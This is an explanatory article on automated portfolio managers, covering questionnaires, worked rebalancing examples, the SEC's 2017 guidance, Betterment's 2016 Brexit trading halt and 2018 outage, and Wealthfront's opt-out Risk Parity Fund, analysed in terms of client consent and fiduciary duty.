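# Automated portfolio managers, 2015–2026: market stress, client overrides, enforcement cases, and lessons for AI agents

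## How automated portfolio managers work and what clients authorize

An automated portfolio manager, often called a robo-adviser, is a service whose software chooses, buys and sells investments for a client under a standing authorization. The client fills in an online questionnaire and moves money into an account, and the software then places trades without the client approving each one. Many of these services buy mainly exchange-traded funds (ETFs), which are baskets of shares or bonds that trade on an exchange like a single share.

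The services are cheap. Wealthfront, a large American one, earned about 0.22% a year on the money it managed in the quarter to July 2026, or $22 a year on a $10,000 account (Sanders, 2026, *Wealthfront Q2 Earnings Call Highlights*). A human adviser's time costs much the same whether the client has $10,000 or $1 million, so people with small savings often go without advice.

Human advice is also less personal than it looks. *Robo-Advising* (Bianchi and Brière, 2021) cites a study of about 10,000 Canadian advisers and 800,000 clients. All the client characteristics the researchers could observe, such as age, income, wealth and risk tolerance, explained only 12% of the differences in how much risk clients carried. Adding the adviser's identity raised that to 30%. Automated managers at least treat clients who give the same answers alike.

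### The industry and its size

Wealthfront opened its automated account in 2011 and says it held $79.5 million in it within a year. By 2015 the four largest American services together managed over $76 billion, according to *Robo-advisers and Investor Behavior* (Loos, Ma and colleagues, 2024). Klass and Perelman (2018) put the worldwide total at more than $200 billion, and Bianchi and Brière (2021) cited an industry estimate of about $1 trillion.

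The market probably did not grow fivefold in those three years. The later count likely included services that the earlier one left out, such as those where human advisers do part of the work. Forecasters at the time expected the market to reach between $1.7 trillion and $4.6 trillion by 2022, a wide range that suggests estimates of the market were loose.

Large banks also entered the market, and some later left. JPMorgan and Goldman Sachs announced digital services in 2020. In 2024, JPMorgan closed its service and Goldman transferred its clients' accounts to Betterment, one of the early independent firms.

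Company filings are more reliable than industry estimates, but their totals can include money outside automated portfolios. Wealthfront listed on the stock market in December 2025, according to Quartr's *Wealthfront (WLTH) Q3 2026 earnings summary* (2026). At the end of June 2026, Wealthfront (2026) had 1.49 million clients and $99.1 billion on its platform, of which $54.3 billion was in investment accounts. The rest was in cash accounts, which have no portfolio to manage. Wealthsimple (2026), a Canadian firm, reported $169.2 billion (presumably Canadian dollars) and 3.8 million clients in November 2026, but that total covers the whole company.

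Firms are still entering the market. Edward Jones, a brokerage with a large network of branch advisers, is adding a service that combines software with those advisers (Shaw, 2026, *Why Edward Jones is finally chasing next-gen investors with a hybrid robo*). In October 2026 the investing platform M1 launched an AI adviser that works without human advisers (Cohen, 2026, *M1 Advisor bets AI can serve clients wealth managers turn away*).

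### From questionnaire to first trade

A 35-year-old woman has $10,000 and wants it to grow until she retires. The sign-up page asks for her age, income and net worth, what the money is for, when she will need it, and how she feels about losing some of it. According to Bianchi and Brière, most services rely on how much risk clients say they are willing to take. Some also estimate how much clients can afford to lose, using information such as their debts and regular expenses. These can differ a good deal, since a client may be comfortable with risk but need the money for next month's rent.

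Software often can't ask a client what she meant by an answer on a questionnaire, as a human adviser could. In February 2017 the staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, issued guidance on robo-advisers, which the law firm collection Morgan Lewis' *Investment Adviser Perspectives* (2017) reprints in full. The staff had found that some questionnaires asked for little beyond age, income and goals, and that some left no room to explain an answer. The software also rarely counts savings held elsewhere, so it may treat a client with a large pension already in shares the same as one with no other savings.

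From the answers the software works out a risk score, the number that decides which portfolio she gets. Each score leads to a model portfolio: a preset list of funds and percentages that the firm holds for everyone with that score. Suppose hers is 60% stocks and 40% bonds. (Real model portfolios usually have more than two funds, but two are enough to show the mechanism.)

Where does the 60% come from? Many firms start from the portfolio theory that Harry Markowitz published in 1952, which looks for the mix with the best expected return at a given level of risk. In a survey of 219 services that Bianchi and Brière cite, about 40% used Markowitz's method or a variant of it. With one risky fund and one safe asset, the method reduces to a short formula:

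*share in stocks = expected extra return ÷ (risk aversion × variance)*

Suppose the firm expects stocks to beat the safe asset by 6% a year, with a standard deviation of 20%, which makes the variance 0.04. If the questionnaire gives the client a risk aversion of 2.5, her share in stocks is 0.06 ÷ (2.5 × 0.04), or 60%. A more cautious client with a risk aversion of 5 gets 30%. If the firm expected 4% instead of 6%, the first client would get 40% in stocks with the same answers. The firm's forecast affects her allocation as much as her risk aversion does, but it doesn't appear on the questionnaire. This is probably one reason why, as Bianchi and Brière note, different services recommend quite different portfolios to the same kind of investor.

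She accepts the proposal and transfers her $10,000. The software buys $6,000 of the stock fund and $4,000 of the bond fund. Later deposits go into the same funds.

Some robo-advisers propose a portfolio but leave the final choice to the client. Loos and colleagues studied one at a German bank where the client enters an amount, a deposit schedule, a risk level and a time horizon, and the software proposes a mix of investments. The client then chooses ETFs, actively managed funds or a combination, and can replace any proposed fund before any trades are made. Even so, joining raised the share of risky assets in clients' portfolios by 9.5 percentage points, from an average of 44.6%. The effect was at least as strong among clients who signed up soon after the bank contacted them at a randomly assigned time, which suggests that it didn't arise only because people who already wanted more risk chose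 to join.

### Rebalancing, with numbers

Suppose stocks then fall by 30% and bond prices don't change. Her $6,000 of stocks is now worth $4,200 and her bonds are still worth $4,000, so the account is worth $8,200, with 51% in stocks. Rebalancing means trading to bring a portfolio back to its target percentages after prices move. To bring stocks back to 60% of the account, or $4,920, the software sells $720 of bonds and buys $720 of stocks.

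| | Stocks | Bonds | Total | Share in stocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | $6,000 | $4,000 | $10,000 | 60% |
| After stocks fall 30% | $4,200 | $4,000 | $8,200 | 51% |
| After rebalancing | $4,920 | $3,280 | $8,200 | 60% |

The size of the trade equals the starting value times the target share in stocks, the target share in bonds, and the fractional fall in stock prices: $10,000 × 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.3 = $720. In a portfolio that is 90% stocks, the same crash leads to a purchase of only $270, because there are few bonds to sell.

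The software sells the assets that held up and buys falling stocks to restore the level of risk set by the client's questionnaire. The trade doesn't depend on a judgment that stocks are cheap, and it can look perverse to a client watching on her phone. If stocks climb back to their old price, she has about $10,309, compared with $10,000 without the trade. If they fall another 30% instead, she has $6,724, compared with $6,940 without it.

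She can get back to 60% stocks without selling anything. If she deposits $1,800 after the crash and all of it goes into stocks, she again has $6,000 in stocks and $4,000 in bonds. This can save tax, because selling a fund at a profit in an ordinary taxable account may create a tax bill.

Someone must decide how far a portfolio may drift before the software acts, and whether it then trades or only alerts the client. Bianchi and Brière describe services of both kinds. A service that trades automatically needs the client's permission in advance, while one that only sends alerts leaves the decision to her.

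### What the client signs over

Clients give an automated portfolio manager discretionary authority, the legal power to trade in their accounts without asking before each trade. In an ordinary online brokerage account, by contrast, the client makes every decision. *Digital Advice Platforms* (2019), an outline of the market by the law firm Latham & Watkins, describes both types and a hybrid, in which software manages the money and the client can occasionally meet a human adviser.

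The mandate defines the limits of the manager's authority: which assets, how much risk, which accounts, and for what purpose. A wealthy family might negotiate its mandate with a manager line by line, but a client investing $10,000 mostly sets the mandate by answering a questionnaire, and the firm's standard agreement fills in the rest.

The client keeps some decisions. She can answer the questions again to get a new risk score, and many services let her pick a different portfolio from the one they recommended. She can also deposit or withdraw money and close the account. However, she usually has to tell the firm when her circumstances change, and she may owe tax if she sells everything. The SEC's *Investor Bulletin* on robo-advisers suggests finding out before signing up whether the firm can freeze sales, which would temporarily stop clients from turning their investments into cash.

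The firm decides which funds to hold, in what percentages, when and how to trade, and how to change the software that does this. Some services allow a little customization, but a client generally cannot tell the software not to trade her stocks this week. She can change her risk score or withdraw her money, but either step affects more than the one trade she might object to.

In return, the firm owes the client a fiduciary duty, a legal duty to act in the client's interest and fully disclose conflicts of interest. The Columbia Law Review article *Are Robots Good Fiduciaries?* examines whether firms that sell algorithmic recommendations can meet that duty. So far, the SEC has held them to it like any other adviser. The duty binds the firm, so it can't excuse a breach by blaming its algorithm.

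US investment advisers make much of their disclosure in the Form ADV brochure, which must describe their services, fees and conflicts of interest. The Massachusetts Secretary of the Commonwealth, whose office regulates securities in that state, refers investors to the brochure for the risks particular to each firm. The brochure is public and free, and it is probably the best single source on what a given service is supposed to do.

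When the SEC concludes that a firm's conduct did not match its brochure or otherwise broke the law, the case often ends in a settled order, which contains published findings that the firm usually neither admits nor denies. These orders are detailed and draw on internal records that outsiders would not otherwise see. However, they give the regulator's version of events, which no court has tested, and a firm may settle simply because fighting would cost more.

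### The SEC staff's 2017 guidance

The SEC released the guidance and the investor bulletin on February 23, 2017 (SEC, 2017). Without creating new rules, the staff suggested how firms with little or no human contact with clients might comply with the Investment Advisers Act of 1940, which already applied to them.

Most of the document is about disclosure. A client may never speak to anyone, so she may have only web pages and emails to rely on. The staff suggested telling her that an algorithm manages her account, what it assumes, and where it falls short. One of their example warnings, that the algorithm might rebalance without regard to market conditions or more often than she expects, could apply to the $720 trade above. They also wanted firms to describe when they might override the algorithm, for instance by halting trading in a stressed market. An override is any act by which a client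 or the firm stops or changes what the software would otherwise do.

On the advice itself, the staff were concerned with whether the questionnaire collects enough information to show that the portfolio suits the client, and whether anything happens when her answers contradict each other. They suggested pop-up warnings, or a system that flags the contradiction so the firm can follow up. They also suggested that if a client picks a portfolio the firm thinks is wrong for her, the firm consider explaining why it prefers another.

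The part on compliance is the most useful for judging later cases. The law requires every registered adviser to have written policies, review them each year, and appoint a chief compliance officer. The staff added that robo-advisers should consider policies on testing their code before it goes live and periodically afterwards, checking that it performs as they have told clients, overseeing any outside company that wrote it, and telling clients about code changes that may materially affect their portfolios.

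The guidance calls for clients to be notified of changes to the software, but it does not require their consent. If a client dislikes a change, her remedy is to leave.

Firms did not follow all of this guidance. In November 2021, after a round of examinations, SEC staff issued an alert saying that nearly every robo-adviser they examined had received a deficiency letter, according to a summary by the law firm Seward & Kissel (2021). Compliance programs and portfolio management were among the most common problems. A deficiency letter lists things to fix and is much less serious than a finding of fraud, but it is still a poor result that nearly every firm examined received one almost five years after the guidance.

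### Three questions to put to each case

When something goes wrong with an automated portfolio manager, people tend to ask whether the algorithm failed. That runs together three things:

- What did the software do?
- What could the client see, and what could she stop?
- Who set the rules?

In the rebalancing example, the software sold $720 of bonds and bought $720 of stocks. The client could see the trade in her account, most likely after it happened, and could have prevented it only by changing her score or leaving beforehand. The firm set the target percentages and the drift that triggered the trade, and her answers put her in that portfolio.

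Software may follow its instructions perfectly when the instructions are the problem, as when Schwab set the cash share in its portfolios to earn revenue for itself. In other cases, the software may not match the firm's description of it, as happened with tax-loss harvesting (selling investments at a loss to reduce a client's tax) at Wealthfront and Betterment. A client watching her account closely would have had a fair chance of noticing a large cash balance, but almost no chance of noticing that the code did not match the brochure.

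## Betterment's trading halt in June 2016 and the website failures of February 2018

On June 24, 2016, the morning after the United Kingdom voted to leave the European Union, Betterment's staff overrode its software in a stressed market and held back all client trades for more than two hours. The firm did not tell clients who had opened accounts with it directly. The halt came eight months before the SEC staff issued their guidance.

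### The morning of June 24, 2016

Betterment managed about $4.8 billion when it halted trading, according to Reuters' *Robo Adviser Betterment Suspended Trading During Brexit Upheaval*. American Banker's *Robo Advisers Brexit Trading Freeze Backfires* gives the fullest account of that morning and quotes the firm's spokesman, Joe Ziemer. He said staff began watching the night before, when news outlets first reported that Leave might win. Futures on US shares, which trade overnight, moved sharply, and European markets were in turmoil when they opened. The team concluded that the American open would be a bad time for long-term investors to trade.

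US exchanges open at 9:30 a.m., and Betterment never traded in the first half hour, so its software would normally have started at 10. That day staff extended the wait and watched for signs that the market had settled. They monitored the bid-ask spread, the gap between the highest price a buyer offers and the lowest price a seller accepts, which is a cost to anyone who trades. They also looked for the return of market makers, the firms that stand ready to buy and sell all day. Ziemer said conditions had generally normalized at around 11:45, and Betterment processed all the outstanding transactions.

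Other reports give slightly different times. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the halt ran from 9:30 to noon, and Ziemer confirmed the noon end time to ThinkAdvisor for *Why Betterment Delayed Trading After Brexit Vote* (2016). FPPad, a broadcast for financial advisers, gave 10 to noon. The times differ mainly because some include the usual half-hour delay. Beyond that delay, the halt lasted between 1¾ and 2 hours.

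What clients heard depended on how they had come to Betterment. Some had signed up directly. Others had a human adviser who used the firm's platform for professionals, Betterment Institutional, to run their portfolios. The advisers got a short email that morning, in which Tom Kimberly, the head of that platform, wrote that the firm had "elected to suspend trading during this initial period of increased volatility", as Shidler (2016), in *Betterment shut down trading post-Brexit to dodge 'trading blindly into extraordinary volatility'*, reported. A longer explanation followed only after a network of advisers asked when the suspension would end. Direct clients got nothing. (ThinkAdvisor reported that day that Betterment had emailed "clients", which almost certainly means the advisers.)

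Ziemer explained the silence by saying that retail clients rely on the firm's expertise for day-to-day decisions. Betterment's chief executive, Jon Stein, told CNBC that the one thing he would do differently was put a notification in the app (Shidler, 2016, *Betterment explains why its Brexit-sparked trading halt on Friday wasn't 'suspended' trading*).

### What the agreement allowed

Betterment defended the halt as an ordinary use of discretionary authority. In a blog post the following Monday, quoted in InvestmentNews' *Betterment's move to halt trading following Brexit vote sparks controversy* (2016), the firm justified such decisions with the phrase "because we are your fiduciary". Ziemer complained that people were treating the firm as a day-trading platform. Sullivan's *401(k) Robo-Advisor Betterment Halted Trading During Brexit* quotes Boris Khentov, a Betterment vice president, as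 saying that when the firm expects highly unpredictable volatility, "what we do is not trade into it".

Much of the coverage pointed to a website-access clause that FPPad found on page 65 of the retail agreement, but the clause is a weaker basis for the halt than the coverage suggested. Law Insider's *Common use of Access Interruptions Clause in Contracts* reproduces a version in which Betterment reserves the right to suspend access without notice for system repairs and upgrades. A separate sentence lists market volatility, software failure and government action among the reasons the website or account may be unavailable. The clause also frees Betterment from liability for resulting losses. It appears to be protection against breakdowns, but nothing had broken down on June 24.

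A second clause, reproduced in Law Insider's *No Market Timing*, fits better. Under it, the client's grant of discretionary authority includes the power to decide when to place orders, and a client who wants to control the time of day her account trades should not use the service. If the 2016 agreement had the same wording, Betterment had the right to wait until 11:45, or even until 3 p.m.

CFA Institute's *Controlling Trading Behavior Is a Slippery Slope for Advisers* (2016) criticized the agreement for not telling clients what would lead the firm to stop or resume trading. It added that Betterment had never halted trading before, even on days that were about as volatile. American Banker asked the firm how much volatility would trigger a suspension and did not get an answer.

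### Why a volatile open is a bad time to trade funds

Betterment's portfolios held only ETFs. An ETF's share price normally stays very close to the value of the stocks or bonds it owns, because if the shares become cheaper than the holdings, market makers can buy the shares and profit from the gap, which pushes the price back up. But market makers need to know what the holdings are worth to do this, and when the market opens chaotically, they may not.

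On Monday, August 24, 2015, the S&P 500 index of large US companies fell as much as 5.3% in the opening minutes. The iShares Core S&P 500 ETF, a $65 billion fund that owns those same companies, fell as much as 26%, about 20 percentage points below its fair value, according to InvestSMART. *Happy Anniversary, ETF Investors* gives the fund's low as $147.21 and its close as $190.52. An investor who sold at the low would have received about $4,640 for shares worth $6,000 at the close.

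The Guggenheim Equal Weight S&P 500 ETF also traded below $50, although its stocks were never worth less than $71 a share, according to the analyst Dave Nadig in InvestmentNews' *Wild market volatility puts fresh focus on workings of ETFs*. Exchanges automatically pause a security when its price moves too far too fast, and these pauses made matters worse by making it harder to trade. Markets Media's *August Volatility Draws SEC Scrutiny on ETFs* gives an estimate of more than 1,000 ETF pauses that morning, about 85% of all trading halts that day. SEC economists found that neither a fund's size nor its average daily dollar volume helped predict which ETFs paused, so sticking to big, popular funds was not a reliable defense.

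Prices like these can hurt sellers and also cause rebalancing software to trade the wrong amount. For the client with $6,000 in a stock fund and $4,000 in bonds, a true fall of 5.3% calls for moving about $127 from bonds to stocks. Software that used the fund's price at its low would have calculated a 26% fall and tried to move $624.

So there is a good case for waiting out the first half hour. Dimensional, a conventional fund company, says it also sits out the early moments after the open when it needs to. Ziemer told ThinkAdvisor that the half-hour rule had let Betterment's clients "completely sidestep" the 2015 crash. That may slightly overstate the benefit, since InvestSMART reported that one large fund recovered only about an hour after the open.

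The case for the rest of the June 2016 halt is weaker. Michael Kitces, a financial planner who co-founded the advisers' network, pointed out that most of the selling happened in the first 30 minutes and that the market was flat afterwards. Tad Borek, a reader of Shidler's report who looked at the price charts, also found extreme swings in ETFs only within the half hour that Betterment always skipped. He reckoned that sellers got less on average by waiting until noon, while buyers may have gained. This is only a reader's comment, but Betterment's side has no figures, because Ziemer listed what the team had watched without giving the readings.

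Betterment's competitors Wealthfront, SigFig, FutureAdvisor, Personal Capital and Vanguard's advice service all stayed open. Wealthfront called trading orderly and saw no reason to stop. Mike Sha, SigFig's chief executive, told InvestmentNews that a halt makes sense when trades aren't being executed properly, which he didn't think was happening. The Waiter's Pad's *John Stein* (2016) quotes Stein's later remark on a podcast that "all the major banks paused trading" that day.

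### February 5, 2018

On Monday, February 5, 2018, the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large US companies, fell by nearly 1,600 points during the day, at that time its largest intraday fall in points, and closed down 4.6%. Betterment's clients could not log in for about 30 minutes that afternoon, which the firm blamed on "particularly high volume", according to InvestmentNews' *Market pullback presents robo-advisers with biggest test yet* (2018). Both the app and the website failed. Bank Innovation's *As the Dow Crashes, Betterment, Wealthfront Users Locked Out of Site* (2018) reported at the time that some people who did get in found the site too slow to use.

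Wealthfront's site also went down, for what the firm described only as "a short period of time". Neither company gave a figure for the surge in visitors, so it's hard to tell whether they had planned badly or the surge was exceptional. BNN (2018) also noted outages at Vanguard and Charles Schwab, which had been handling investors' money for decades, so the problem wasn't limited to automated managers.

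Betterment's software apparently kept trading while clients were locked out. A spokesman told Business Insider that rebalancing and tax-loss harvesting had continued throughout, in a story reposted as *Betterment and Wealthfront websites crash during market bloodbath* (2018). The only evidence is the firm's word, but the claim is plausible because a login page can fail without affecting the system that places orders. Wealthfront's published statements dealt only with logging in.

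In 2016, staff stopped the software and clients' orders sat in a queue. In 2018 the software kept working, but for half an hour clients could neither see what it was doing nor change their instructions. The sums involved were probably small. The S&P 500 fell 4.1% that day, which would have taken our client's stocks from 60% of her account to 59%. That was likely too little drift to cause a trade, and a full rebalancing would have moved only about $98. In a faster fall, or with a riskier strategy, losing access for half an hour could matter much more.

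### Is a locked door good for clients?

After the 2018 failures, a writer at Advisorpedia guessed that most clients logging in had wanted to sell. He suggested, half joking, that the "magic elixir" of automated portfolio managers might be that they crash easily and so prevent knee-jerk decisions. People who sell in a market crash often do miss the recovery, but he was guessing about why clients logged in. Some may only have wanted to check their accounts, and it would take data on their trades to show what clients do when markets fall.

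Lex Sokolin, an executive at a competing technology firm, made the argument about 2016 more carefully, telling American Banker that he saw nothing controversial in protecting clients from well-defined behavioral mistakes as long as the firm explicitly discloses the practice in its Form ADV.

Defenders of the halt tended to conflate two reasons for it, avoiding bad prices and preventing panic selling. A pause to avoid bad prices can end when spreads narrow, but a pause to prevent panic selling has no natural end, because the further the market falls, the more clients want to sell and the stronger the reason for keeping them in. *What Betterment's Trading Halt After Brexit Teaches About Robo Advisors* (Hatzakis, 2016) quotes Barry Bernstein, a securities specialist, who asked what would have happened if the market had kept falling, and when Betterment would have resumed trading. The firm had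 published nothing that would let a client work out the answer.

A trading halt also blocks clients who need money for a house purchase along with those who are frightened, and it blocks buyers as well as sellers. Kitces imagined a client who couldn't buy at a discount that morning and told her adviser in the afternoon, "You've cost me money." Advisers had a further grievance, because they had hired Betterment to carry out their decisions. Aaron Klein, who ran a firm that makes risk-analysis software, thought the halt defensible for Betterment's direct clients, who had hired it to use its own judgment.

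The more basic objection is that clients can't withdraw their consent while they are unable to trade. A client of an automated manager approves the arrangement once, and her continued agreement rests on being able to change it or leave. While she can't, the firm is relying on an approval that may be years old. Of 644 readers of a CFA Institute newsletter for investment professionals, 66% said that firms should never limit clients' trading without their permission, 15% would allow it in extraordinary situations, and 19% would allow it when the adviser believes it serves the client. Most of these readers work in the industry, and clients might answer differently.

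The consent objection is right in principle, but the harm in these two cases is easy to overstate. An order that a Betterment client entered at 9:30 on June 24 went through before noon. If she had owned an ordinary mutual fund, which prices once a day, she would have waited until the close. But unlike mutual fund investors, who know that rule before they buy, Betterment's clients learned the rule that applied to them from the newspapers.

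A firm can also slow clients down without locking them out. Betterment already showed clients the tax they would probably owe before they made a trade, and Stein said that 75% of those facing a large bill decided not to go ahead. Vanguard's clients had to phone an adviser, who would try to calm them but would make the trade if they insisted.

Dan Egan, who worked on behavioral research at Betterment, discusses in the podcast *What Robo-Advisors Can Teach Human Advisors* how contacting clients during volatile markets can backfire. This is a good reason not to email every client, but it doesn't justify withholding a notice from someone who is trying to trade. Stein told the Wall Street Journal after the halt that the firm was considering notices for clients at the moment they try to trade.

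Betterment still has broad power to decide when its software trades. According to its February 2026 brochure (Betterment, 2026), the company managed $65.1 billion on a discretionary basis and could buy and sell "when we determine it is appropriate to do so". Its *Rebalancing and Auto-Adjust Disclosure* allows it to delay rebalancing to put other trades first, including on days when extreme markets cause heavy trading, and to turn off automated rebalancing when it judges that this serves clients.

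Clients can now switch off several of the automated features, but they do so through the website or app, so an outage can leave them unable to make the change. In August 2024, during one of the year's biggest sell-offs, thousands of users reported trouble with Schwab, Fidelity and Vanguard, according to ABC News' *Schwab, Fidelity, other online trading brokerages appear to go dark* (2024). The reports peaked just before 10 a.m., about half an hour after the market opened.

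## Wealthfront's Risk Parity Fund: adding a new strategy unless the client objects

In February 2018 Wealthfront opened its own Risk Parity Fund, which invested with borrowed money, and began moving up to a fifth of many existing clients' portfolios into the fund unless they objected.

### Enrollment by default

Wealthfront (2018) announced the Risk Parity Fund on February 22, a month after it started trading. The firm modeled the fund on the All Weather strategy of Bridgewater Associates, a hedge fund company that accepted only clients with $100 million or more. Wealthfront planned to add the fund to taxable accounts of at least $100,000, and its launch post gave clients two weeks to opt out. Bloomberg's *Wealthfront has courted controversy with risk-parity fund* (2019) reports that clients had to log in to decline, and that if they did nothing, the software could put up to 20% of their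 account into the fund.

The fund charged 0.50% a year. The other funds in Wealthfront's portfolios charged an average of 0.15%, according to Bloomberg Businessweek's *Wealthfront Wants to Make Investing Complicated Again*. Because the new fund would make up only part of each account, Wealthfront estimated that it would raise a client's average fund cost by 0.08 percentage points, or $80 a year on $100,000.

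The new fund's fee went to a wholly owned Wealthfront subsidiary, while fees on the ETFs went to outside companies such as Vanguard. On a $100,000 account with $20,000 in the fund, the subsidiary collected $100 a year. Wealthfront already earned up to $250 a year for managing the same account.

Wealthfront's *Risk Parity Whitepaper* gives two practical reasons for using an in-house fund. US lending rules would have prevented an individual account from borrowing as much as the strategy needed, and trading the same ETFs inside clients' accounts would have interfered with tax-loss harvesting.

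### How risk parity works

In a portfolio of 60% stocks and 40% bonds, nearly all of the risk comes from the stocks. Suppose stocks have a volatility (the standard deviation of their yearly returns) of 16%, bonds have a volatility of 5%, and the two move independently. The stocks then contribute 0.6 × 16% = 9.6%, and the bonds 0.4 × 5% = 2%. Because the two are independent, the portfolio's volatility is the square root of the sum of the squares, √(9.6² + 2²), or about 9.8%. The bonds add only 0.2 percentage points to the volatility from stocks.

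Risk parity sets the weights so that each asset contributes the same amount of risk. With two assets, that means weights inversely proportional to volatility:

*share in stocks = (1/16) ÷ (1/16 + 1/5) = 24%*

The other 76% goes into bonds. Each part now contributes a swing of 3.8%, and the portfolio's volatility is 5.4%.

A portfolio like this has a low expected return, so the manager borrows to scale it up. Wealthfront aimed for a volatility of 12%, about 2.2 times this portfolio's 5.4%. For every $100 of clients' money, the fund in this example would borrow $123 and hold $53 of stocks and $170 of bonds.

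Wealthfront's fund borrowed through total return swaps, in which a bank pays the fund whatever a given ETF earns, and the fund pays the bank interest plus any loss on the ETF. This has the same effect as buying the ETF with a loan. The real fund invested in six or seven kinds of assets, but its mix looked much like the example's. In the year to October 2019, US bonds alone averaged more than 150% of the fund's value (Wealthfront, 2019).

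The strategy does badly when stocks and bonds fall together. If stocks lose 20% and bonds lose 5%, the fund in the example loses about $19 of its $100, while an ordinary 60/40 portfolio loses $14. The fund then holds $204 of assets with $81 of its own money, so it is more leveraged than before.

Volatility usually jumps when markets fall. If the fund's volatility forecasts for stocks and bonds both double, the 12% target allows only about $90 of assets, so the fund has to sell $114 of stocks and bonds, more than half of what it holds, soon after their prices have dropped. A client who had agreed to software that buys stocks when they fall now had part of her account in a fund that could sell stocks at those times.

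Wealthfront based its case for the fund on a backtest, which applied the fund's rules to past prices. The rules would have earned 11.3% a year from June 1996 to September 2017. The firm estimated that adding the fund could raise a client's return by up to 0.25% a year. It also warned readers to take comparisons between the backtest and real funds' returns with "a significant grain (perhaps even a hill) of salt". The backtest left out trading costs and assumed that banks would keep lending on fixed terms throughout. Bonds also had a long run of strong returns during those 21 years, which suits a strategy that borrows to buy them.

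### Complaints and a fee cut

Clients soon complained on social media. Austin Johnsen, an executive at the streaming site Twitch, wrote that he was opting out "until someone can better explain to me why I should have it".

Wealthfront halved the fund's fee to 0.25% on April 18 (Wealthfront, 2018). Chief executive Andy Rachleff said Vanguard had inspired the move by cutting fees as its funds grew (InvestmentNews, *Wealthfront cutting costs on its risk parity mutual fund*, 2018). He was franker with Verhage and Burger of Bloomberg, telling them that the firm had expected clients to compare the fee with those of other risk parity funds, but clients had instead compared it with ETF fees. He also said he would start with the lower fee if he could launch the fund again.

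Wealthfront kept the automatic enrollment. Zweig pointed out in *When Your Investing Robot Has a Mind of Its Own* that the fund lost 9% in its first four months and that the software continued to buy it for clients who hadn't opted out. By the end of October 2018, investors had put in $986 million and taken out $146 million.

The stated fee also left out the cost of the swaps. Cullen Roche, an asset manager and persistent critic of the fund, guessed that the full cost was between 0.5% and 2% a year. The fund's accounts allow a better estimate. In October 2019 it had swaps on $2.15 billion of ETFs, against $998 million of assets, and paid JPMorgan between 0.12% and 0.65% above a benchmark interest rate. That comes to roughly 0.7% to 1.2% of the fund's value a year, on top of the 0.25% fee. Some such cost is unavoidable in a fund that borrows, but a client who read only the stated fee would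 have missed most of what she was paying.

### The crash of 2020 and the end of the fund

The fund returned 29% in its second year, which ended in October 2019. Its benchmark, an index with 60% in world stocks and 40% in global bonds, returned 12%.

When Covid-19 reached the markets in the first quarter of 2020, the fund lost 21.19%, its worst quarter, according to Wealthfront (2024). World stocks lost 21.4% in the same quarter, according to Cambridge Associates' *Market Matters March 2020* (2020). The fund was designed to be about as volatile as a 60/40 portfolio, which probably lost about 13%, assuming its bonds ended the quarter roughly where they started.

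Other risk parity funds also fell, but mostly by less. Institutional Investor's *Risk Parity Is Supposed to Be All Weather. That's Not Happening* (2020) reports a comparison of ten such funds by the research firm Markov Processes International. Their largest falls from peak to trough averaged 22.2%, similar to ordinary 60/40 portfolios. Wealthfront's fund had the largest, at 42.8%. A client with $20,000 in it at the peak would have had $11,440 at the bottom, about $4,100 less than in a fund with the average fall. That difference was about 4% of a $100,000 account, so the 20% cap limited the loss.

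The recovery helped the fund much less than its benchmark. In the year to October 2020, the fund lost 13% while the benchmark gained 5%. The selling described above probably explains part of the gap, since a fund that cuts its holdings at the bottom gains less when prices rise. Markov estimated that risk parity funds' average leverage (their borrowing relative to their own money) fell from 80% in January to under 30% by April 9.

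How much a fund sells depends on the length of the period it uses to estimate volatility, which few clients would think to ask about. The S&P risk parity indices, which use 15 years of data, reduced their leverage only slightly in March 2020, according to S&P Dow Jones Indices' *Q1 2020 Performance Review for the S&P Risk Parity Indices* (2020).

The fund's last annual report (Wealthfront, 2024) gives its full performance record. The table scales that record to $10,000 invested on January 22, 2018, a few weeks before clients' money arrived.

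| End of October | Risk Parity Fund | 60/40 benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | $8,432 | $9,399 |
| 2019 | $10,884 | $10,506 |
| 2020 | $9,475 | $11,072 |
| 2021 | $11,185 | $13,542 |
| 2022 | $8,390 | $10,942 |
| 2023 | $8,120 | $11,709 |
| 2024 | $9,777 | $14,468 |

After almost seven years, the fund had lost a little money while the benchmark had gained 45%. (The benchmark is an index and pays no fees, which flatters it slightly.)

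The poor results were partly bad luck. Over the period, world stocks returned 9.4% a year and global bonds lost 0.5% a year, which is close to the worst combination for a strategy that borrows to buy bonds. Wealthfront (2021) reasonably described the markets of late 2020 and early 2021 as "far from typical", since world stocks had done better in those six months than in 97.5% of all six-month periods since 1970. The results don't prove that the idea was foolish in 2018, and no level of returns could settle whether clients had agreed to it.

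On November 4, 2024, Wealthfront announced that it was dropping the fund from its recommended portfolios. It finished liquidating the fund by January 16, 2025, according to Wealthfront's *Important Updates Regarding the Risk Parity Fund*. The fund still held $1.29 billion in October 2024 and had paid Wealthfront's subsidiary $3.05 million in fees that year.

### Had clients agreed to this?

Wealthfront can make a decent case that clients had agreed to the change. They gave the firm discretionary authority, which normally includes choosing the funds. The firm also told them about the change and let them refuse it, which is more than some contracts require. U.S. Bank's *Investment Advisory Agreement* for another automated service lets the provider modify its investment programs "at any time in its discretion without notifying Client".

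Clients' accounts, goals and risk scores also stayed the same, and the firm believed that the fund would improve their returns for the risk they took. If the firm had required every client's consent, many would never have answered and would have kept the portfolio they had when they joined. That is a real drawback, because people hire an automated manager partly to avoid making these decisions.

The clients could argue that Wealthfront had attracted them with cheap funds that track the market, and that a fund that borrows through swaps is a different kind of investment. The same U.S. Bank contract that gives the provider broad discretion over its programs also prohibits margin borrowing and short selling. So a mandate can let the manager choose the funds and still limit the kinds of risk it may take.

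Wealthfront itself warned, in both the launch announcement and the fund's prospectus, that the fund was suitable only for investors who understood derivatives, would accept a high degree of risk, and "intend to actively monitor and manage their investments." Few people who let software manage their savings fit that description, and the usual sign-up questions would not reveal whether a client understood derivatives such as swaps.

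Wealthfront's clients were plainly the fund's main customers, because they had no minimum investment while people buying the fund directly generally needed $5 million. That weakens the possible defense that the warning was standard legal language for direct buyers, though Wealthfront could also reply that under a discretionary mandate the firm does the monitoring.

Critics also pointed to a conflict of interest. In InvestmentNews' *Wealthfront creates in-house mutual fund to introduce risk parity strategy*, Micah Hauptman of the Consumer Federation of America, an advocacy group, asked why the firm had picked this strategy out of all those available. If Wealthfront wanted more revenue, he said, it could have raised its advisory fee. Roche went further on his site, Pragmatic Capitalism, arguing that a firm using its own higher-fee funds could no longer claim to be a pure fiduciary. He guessed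 that Wealthfront's investors were worried about revenue growth.

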